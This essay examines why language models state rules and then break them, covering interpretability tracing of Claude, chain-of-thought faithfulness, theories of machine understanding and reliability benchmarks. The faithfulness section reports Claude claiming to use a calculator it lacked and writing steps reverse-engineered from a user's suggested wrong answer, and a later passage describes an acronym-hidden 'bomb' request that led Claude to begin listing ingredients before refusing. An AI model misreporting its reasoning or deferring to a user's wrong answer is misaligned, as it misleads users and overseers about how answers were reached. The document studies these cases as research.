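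In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that match a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. They took the idea of a workspace from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses how far the comparison holds, but the results about reporting don't depend on it.

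### Whether the written steps drive the answer

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the result, unlike Claude's explanation of its sum. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced one example in which Claude's written steps matched its internal computation and two in which they didn't. In the matching example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and it computed the square root of 64 and used the result, as it wrote. In one of the others, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that Claude was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out computations that their method misses.

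In the third example, the user asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5, but claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (in radians, it is about 0.76), and tracing showed that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the suggestion made no difference to the result.

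The steps in the third example look like ordinary working, so a reader would probably blame the wrong cosine on poor arithmetic. But the execution account is wrong here, because Claude had chosen the number to fit the answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found in 2026 that steps written after a model seems to have settled on its answer also have little effect. But some written steps must help, since the models in Sinha and colleagues' tests could add up far longer lists with them than without them. A model that can get an answer only by writing out steps has to use those steps. When it can get the answer without them, or can't get it even with them, the steps tell us less about how it reached its answer.

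Text that a model has already written can also keep it on the wrong course, as the commitment account predicts. In another prompt, Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked Claude how to make one. Claude put the word together one letter at a time, without first representing the whole word internally, and then started to give instructions. Once it had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence. It refused only at the start of the next sentence.

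Features that respond to new sentences helped to trigger the refusal, and asking Claude not to use punctuation delayed it. So Claude may have continued its text partly because it had to finish a grammatical sentence. If the same is true when a model breaks a rule it has just explained, a model that has begun "The year 2100 divides by 4, so" would find it easier to correct itself in the next sentence than in this one. But this is a single case, and it involved a request the model had learned to refuse rather than a rule it had broken.

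### Several mechanisms behind one answer

In almost every prompt they traced, Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) build a theory of machine understanding on such findings and call this organisation polyphony. A model's answer comes from many mechanisms, some much more reliable than others, and no central component decides between them.

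In their view, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if "sound circuitry" produces the answer. Sound circuitry means mechanisms that reflect the structure of the problem well enough to give right answers across a stated range of cases. The case at hand must also activate these mechanisms, and they must work on the right information and determine what the model writes.

We treat a person's correct explanation as good evidence of competence because people usually act on the principles they explain. In a model, unconnected circuits may support explaining and acting, so a correct explanation is weaker evidence, but still some evidence. GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme and recognise its own bad rhyme, and Queloz and Beckmann take this as a sign that it had some relevant ability.

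They list four things that could have gone wrong when GPT-4o wrote the rhyme, and the same four could apply to the leap-year reply.

The model may have learned to write the leap-year rule without learning any circuit that checks for the exception.

A model may contain the relevant mechanism, but a particular case may not activate it. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Llama 3, which Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found does arithmetic with a collection of shortcuts, each of which works only for certain ranges of numbers. A model might likewise have a check that is active for 1900 but not for 2100.

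The circuit may be active but misapplied. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always suggested legal turns, but sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist and did much worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that it hadn't learned the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the model's activity. By their account, the model represents its position on the map too weakly during unusual trips and so loses track of where it is. Their explanation reverses the original diagnosis, but the study is forthcoming, and two of its three authors wrote the theory it supports.

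Finally, other mechanisms may override the circuit. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its form. When the premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. Rai and colleagues (2025) found something similar when models had to balance parentheses. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models must already have had a working method.

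Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a shortage of computation, which can stop a model from using a circuit it has. The remedy depends on the cause. If the circuit is absent, the model needs more or better pre-training. If the model has the circuit but doesn't use it properly, post-training may be enough. If the model is short of computation, it needs to write more steps.

These causes only partly match the four accounts. An absent circuit fits the retrieval account, and a misapplied circuit or too little computation fits the execution account. Under the separate-mechanisms account, we would expect some cases not to activate the circuit. Overriding fits the commitment account when the stronger influence comes from the model's own earlier text, but that influence could also come from a common pattern such as "divides by 4, so it is a leap year".

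A diagram of one circuit may not show everything a model uses to do a task. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a set of connections that could do a task alone, then repeated the search while discouraging connections found earlier. Across twenty searches, they found several sets with little overlap. If a known circuit is inactive when a model makes a mistake, another circuit that can do the task may still be active. Finding a crude shortcut also doesn't show that the whole method is bad, since a rough estimate helps Claude get exact answers when it adds numbers.

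### Whether the models only match patterns

Some critics would say this gives language models too much credit, because they match patterns in text and never understand anything. Queloz and Beckmann associate this view with Emily Bender, Gary Marcus and others. On this view, the leap-year reply needs no special explanation, because both of its sentences are likely text and only the first happens to be true.

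Queloz and Beckmann reply that the term "pattern matching" applies equally to good answers and bad ones. A doctor who consults a model needs to know whether its diagnosis depends on how the disease works or only on which words tend to occur together. If critics concede that some pattern matching follows the structure of the problem and deserves more trust, they are making the same distinction as the one between understanding and parroting, in different words.

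Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 to 6, June's number, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. "Pattern matching" is a poor description of this unless the term includes general procedures. With that broader meaning, the term no longer implies that the model will fail on unfamiliar cases.

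The reply is an argument against the view that calling a model a pattern matcher leaves nothing more to find out. It is weaker against a critic who accepts the evidence about circuits but would keep the word "understanding" for people. That critic can make all the same predictions by talking about general and narrow procedures, so the remaining dispute is mostly about words.

Zhang, Queloz and Beckmann all expect a model's explanations to be a poor guide to its performance, but they disagree about the facts. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang argues that the architecture rules out reliable execution at any scale, while Queloz and Beckmann think that models often have the abilities they need but coordinate them badly.

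The parentheses result favours Queloz and Beckmann, since accuracy rose to nearly 100% without a new architecture. Work by Venhoff and colleagues (2026) also favours them. It found that the moves in a reasoning model's chain of thought, such as planning, checking and backtracking, already existed in the model it was built from. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move, then adjusted the original model's internal activity to produce that move. This closed most of the gap between the two models.

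Neither result proves that every task would respond the same way, and a circuit that works for months or parentheses may not work for harder problems. The way Claude adds numbers gives some support to Zhang's more modest claim, that nothing in training forces a model's description of a method to guide its work. His claim about the architecture needs evidence that the failures persist however researchers change a model's coordination, and the interventions so far suggest that they do not.

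### How far the findings extend

The most complete explanations come from the smallest models. Researchers can explain a particular error in a one-layer network that only adds. The probe study used larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and short questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product when researchers traced how it adds, but it is far from the strongest model available today. The work on what models can report used stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, for some analyses, Claude Opus 4.6, but it examined how a model represents and reports concepts, not how often it breaks a rule it has just stated.

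Queloz and Beckmann treat findings on small models as proofs of what is possible. If a small transformer can learn a general method, they argue, a larger one should be able to as well. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how often a larger model uses such a method. The weaknesses of small models may also not carry over to larger ones. One explanation they cite for the success of larger models is that their extra capacity lets them learn rare tasks, whereas a small model learns mainly the common ones. We would expect such a difference on exceptions that seldom matter, like the one for the year 2100.

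Reasoning models present a further difficulty because an attribution graph explains one token at a time, and these models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Researchers would have to decide which tokens to trace, and the decisive mistake may come before the token where the error becomes visible.

Outside researchers also can't record the internal activity of GPT-4 or the commercial models that followed it. This means they can't trace GPT-4o's bad rhyme, for example, though the tools for a similar test exist. In about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues studied, features for possible rhyming words were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line. Someone with access to GPT-4o could look for such features in the poem about the cat. If features for a word that rhymes with "out" were active even though the model wrote "soft", that would mean other mechanisms had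 overridden the rhyme scheme. Finding no such features would suggest that the model had never used the scheme.

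## Tests that repeat easy questions many times

Outside researchers can't record what happens inside a commercial model, but they can ask it the same question again. Suppose a model wrongly answers that 2100 will be a leap year. It may have randomly picked a wrong word on a question it usually gets right. It may fail only when the question is worded a certain way, such as when it asks about February 2100. Or it may be unable to handle century years at all.

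Repeating the identical question would show whether the error was bad luck, because most of the other answers would then be right. Rewording it would show whether the fault was tied to one wording. If the model also failed on 2200 and 2300 in every wording, the most likely explanation would be a missing ability, though some other permanent obstacle could have the same effect.

A single correct answer is also weak evidence. GPT-5 got the car-wash question right seven times out of ten, so most people who tried it once would have seen it succeed. A model that is right only half the time has about a 6% chance of answering correctly four times in a row.

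### Right at least once, or right every time

Two measures summarise repeated tries. The chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is called pass^k. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, credit the first to Chen and colleagues (2021) and the second to Yao and colleagues (2024). If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, then

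$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k$$

A benchmark averages a model's chances of answering correctly over all its questions. If model A has a 90% chance of getting each question right, and model B always gets the same nine questions in ten right and always fails the tenth, both average 90%.

| | Average score | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

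Model A is the better choice if someone can check each answer and try again, as a programmer with a good set of tests can, while Model B is better if nobody checks. With two tries, pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the average score, so if two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on pass@2 scores lower on pass^2 by the same amount.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that applies both measures to easy questions. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One prompt shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

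According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the exam groups its questions into families. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. On the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models couldn't search the web or run code.

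The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and reached 100% on the at-least-once measure. They averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, though the news report *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) gives 85.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on that measure with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

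The 100% may be misleading. If one right answer anywhere in a family is enough, a model can score 100% while always failing one of the four variants.

These scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if it had already caused an error. They asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each candidate question four times and dropped it if all 20 answers were right. This removes questions that no longer challenge any model, but it also keeps some that were answered wrong only once, by chance. If every answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of candidates would be kept.

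Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that frontier models have made significant progress on the benchmark in six months. Some of that progress may come from how the questions were chosen. Even the same models would do better on a second try at questions that were included only because the models happened to get them wrong. Comparing old and new models on the finished set would avoid this problem.

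People also get some of the questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the seeds in the final set, one of the four raters got more than a third of those seeds wrong, though not always the same rater. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on a single attempt, at 97.8%, but its score also covers the variants. A fair comparison on the strict measure would require people to answer every prompt four times, and they would probably remember their earlier answers.

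### What 92.4% says about a single answer

A natural way to read Astra's 92.4% is to ask what accuracy per answer would produce it. If all 16 answers were independent and equally likely to be right, the accuracy would be

$$0.924^{1/16}\approx 0.995$$

or 99.5%. But Astra's measured accuracy on a single try was 97.8%, so it made more than four times as many errors as this calculation implies. Independent errors at the measured rate would have left only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families without a mistake.

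Astra's errors must therefore cluster. Getting 2.2% of answers wrong is equivalent to failing 12 of the 544 prompts every time and never failing the others. The result on the strict measure depends on where such errors fall:

| Where the wrong answers fall | Families with all 16 right |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all prompts and tries | 70% |
| On one variant in each of 12 families, every time | 91% |
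| On all four variants in 3 families, every time | 98% |

The real figure is closest to the middle row. The bottom row can't be right, because Astra scored 100% on the at-least-once measure and so had no family in which it always failed. The 92.4% total rules out errors spread evenly over every answer, but a mixture of patterns could also produce it, so it doesn't prove that Astra always fails the same dozen prompts. The leading five as a group didn't have evenly spread errors either. They averaged 85.8% of families without errors, whereas independent errors at 96% to 98% accuracy would leave roughly 52% to 72%.

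If Astra were right 99.5% of the time on every prompt, a test with ten times as many tries would lower its score from 92.4% to about 45%. If it instead failed the same few variants every time, the score would hardly change. Asking one of those variants again wouldn't help, but changing the question might get the right answer.

Rojas warns that small error rates compound over a task with many steps. Clustering doesn't remove this danger, because a long task usually has different steps, and any of them may be a kind that the model gets wrong.

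A flaw in the test can also make a model fail the same variant repeatedly. If a picture is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will fail every time, and one bad prompt makes the result for its whole family unreliable. Such flaws are harder for outsiders to check because only 112 of the 544 prompts are public.

The number of families also limits how precisely the benchmark can rank models. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues calculated their margins by resampling whole families, which is the right approach when answers within a family tend to be right or wrong together.

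### Images, text and extra reasoning

Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounts for 31%, and miscounting objects for 23%.

Images make up 58% of the prompts but account for a larger share of the errors. Even if all the remaining errors came from text prompts, the models must have gone wrong about twice as often on an image prompt as on a text prompt.

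Reasoning more before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, which include arithmetic and following rules for manipulating symbols. We would expect this from the execution account, because written steps help with a calculation but can't restore a detail the model missed in the picture. A model that misreads the colour of a letter may reason correctly about the wrong colour, so its failure is closer to the tokenization problem with "strawberry" than to breaking a rule.

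Models can also be inconsistent on hard questions that they are able to answer. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks on scientific images, three times each, with tools for running code and inspecting the images. Models with similar pass@3 rates (the share of tasks answered correctly at least once in three attempts) differed in how consistently they succeeded. Gemini 4 Carbon came top by answering 103 tasks correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same, 60% against 59%. Since these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra effort.

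### When a new wording changes the answer

The variants in Humanity's First Exam can change the objects or layout, so one variant may be harder than another. Changing only the wording is a cleaner test. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They gave the original and reworded questions to 13 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and removed random sampling as far as possible.

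Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the result changed for up to 23% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so much of the change cancelled out in the average.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues compared the effect of rewording a question with the random variation between repeated tries. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, it was more common for one of two answers to be right and the other wrong when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen3-8B on one set of factual questions, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording.

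Repeating a question in a single wording doesn't show how a model's results vary with phrasing. When five tries used five different wordings instead of one, the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and the chance of five successes fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points. This fits the retrieval account fairly well, because a method that works on the meaning of a question shouldn't depend on its phrasing. But the model may instead have a sound method that some wordings fail to activate, as Queloz and Beckmann suggest.

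Reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. Turning on thinking in Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 3 points on average, but the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. These models are fairly small, so the result may not hold for the strongest reasoning models.

Faghih and colleagues treat one correct answer among several wordings of a question as a sign of hidden knowledge. This is much more convincing for questions that require a written answer than for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random on each of five wordings has a 76% chance of being right at least once.

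The all-correct measure is sensitive to mistakes in the rewording. If 2% of the new wordings accidentally change the meaning, a question with seven new wordings has about a 13% chance of including at least one bad version. Human checkers agreed with the automatic screening on 97% to 98% of the pairs they judged in the later comparison, so an error rate of about 2% is possible. Such errors can't easily account for the whole effect, but they make the models look somewhat less reliable than they are.

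### Solving the harder problem but not the easier one

Proving theorems and counting mugs take different abilities, so a model may do the first well and the second badly. It is more surprising when a model solves a problem but fails an easier version that needs only some of the same steps. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 732 pairs of questions, each with an easy question and a harder one, to test for this in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each. The easy question asks how many bedrooms there are. The harder one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

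Their consistency score is the chance that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. If $P(a_i)$ and $P(b_i)$ are its chances on the easy and hard question in pair $i$, then

$$CS=\frac{\sum_i P(a_i)P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

GPT-4 Turbo scored highest of the models tested, averaging 92.2% across the three subjects. Some much smaller models scored below 70%.

Occasional slips are enough to bring a model's score below 100%. A model with a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly scores exactly 95%, however it does on the hard ones. Yang and colleagues put the human score at 100% in theory, disregarding carelessness, which leaves out people's slips but counts the models'.

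Comparing the score with ordinary accuracy on the easy questions is more informative. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo got 96.2% of the easy questions right overall and 96.8% when it had solved the hard version, so success on the hard question made almost no difference. If it had failed easy questions because it lacked a necessary step, it would have failed the matching hard questions too, and the score would have been close to 100%. More likely causes are chance, the wording of the easy question or an error in its answer key. For following instructions, the figures were 84.2% and 91.8%, so some of those failures probably came from a difficulty shared by both versions.

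These models are now old. Humanity's First Exam shows that the newest models still get easy questions wrong, but it doesn't pair its questions with harder versions, so it doesn't show whether those models would fail a step they had just carried out in a harder problem.

### Does training favour answers that a program can check?

Karpathy, who popularized the term "jagged intelligence", suggests that models are uneven because developers can use reinforcement learning most effectively where a program can check the answer, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Code can be checked by running tests, but there is no simple check for good advice or good writing. Karpathy also points out that people who complain about silly mistakes have often used a free, outdated model, while those impressed by progress use the newest models for programming and research.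 Some of the apparent unevenness therefore comes from comparing different products.

If training rewards explain this pattern, the cause must be which tasks developers chose to reward, because the number of mugs without steam is as easy to check as the answer to an algebra problem. Developers have had more reason to reward programming than counting mugs. The pattern could also arise because training text contains a great deal of worked mathematics and code, or because a model may lose visual detail before any reasoning starts.

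Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by training two copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and the other on counting objects and following paths in pictures. If Karpathy is right, the second copy should become much more reliable at visual questions it had never seen. If it still misread pictures after thousands of rewarded examples, the way it processes images would be a more likely cause. If it succeeded only on the wordings used in training, that would suggest it had learned another set of narrow procedures.

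Comparing easy tasks that have a checkable answer with easy tasks that don't would also help, provided the models started equally good at both. The progress Google reports on its exam fits Karpathy's explanation, but general improvements in the models would also produce it.

### What a final answer leaves out

All of these tests score final answers, so they give only indirect evidence about models that state a rule and then break it. A model that lists the wrong colours may never have stated a rule. Another may state a correct rule, break it and still give the right number. The scores don't distinguish these cases from a model that misread the question.

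Some families in Humanity's First Exam resemble the leap-year reply more closely. Eight require a model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore what they mean, and 13 require it to follow instructions that go against its natural way of answering. In these 21 families the prompt includes the rule, so a wrong answer will often mean that the model broke a rule it had just read, although it had not explained that rule.

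Reading the wrong answers would give much more direct evidence. According to Faisal, each model answered every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. Astra's error rate was 2.2%, so about 72 of its answers were wrong. If those answers include some working, one person could read them all in a day and count how many state the right method and then depart from it.
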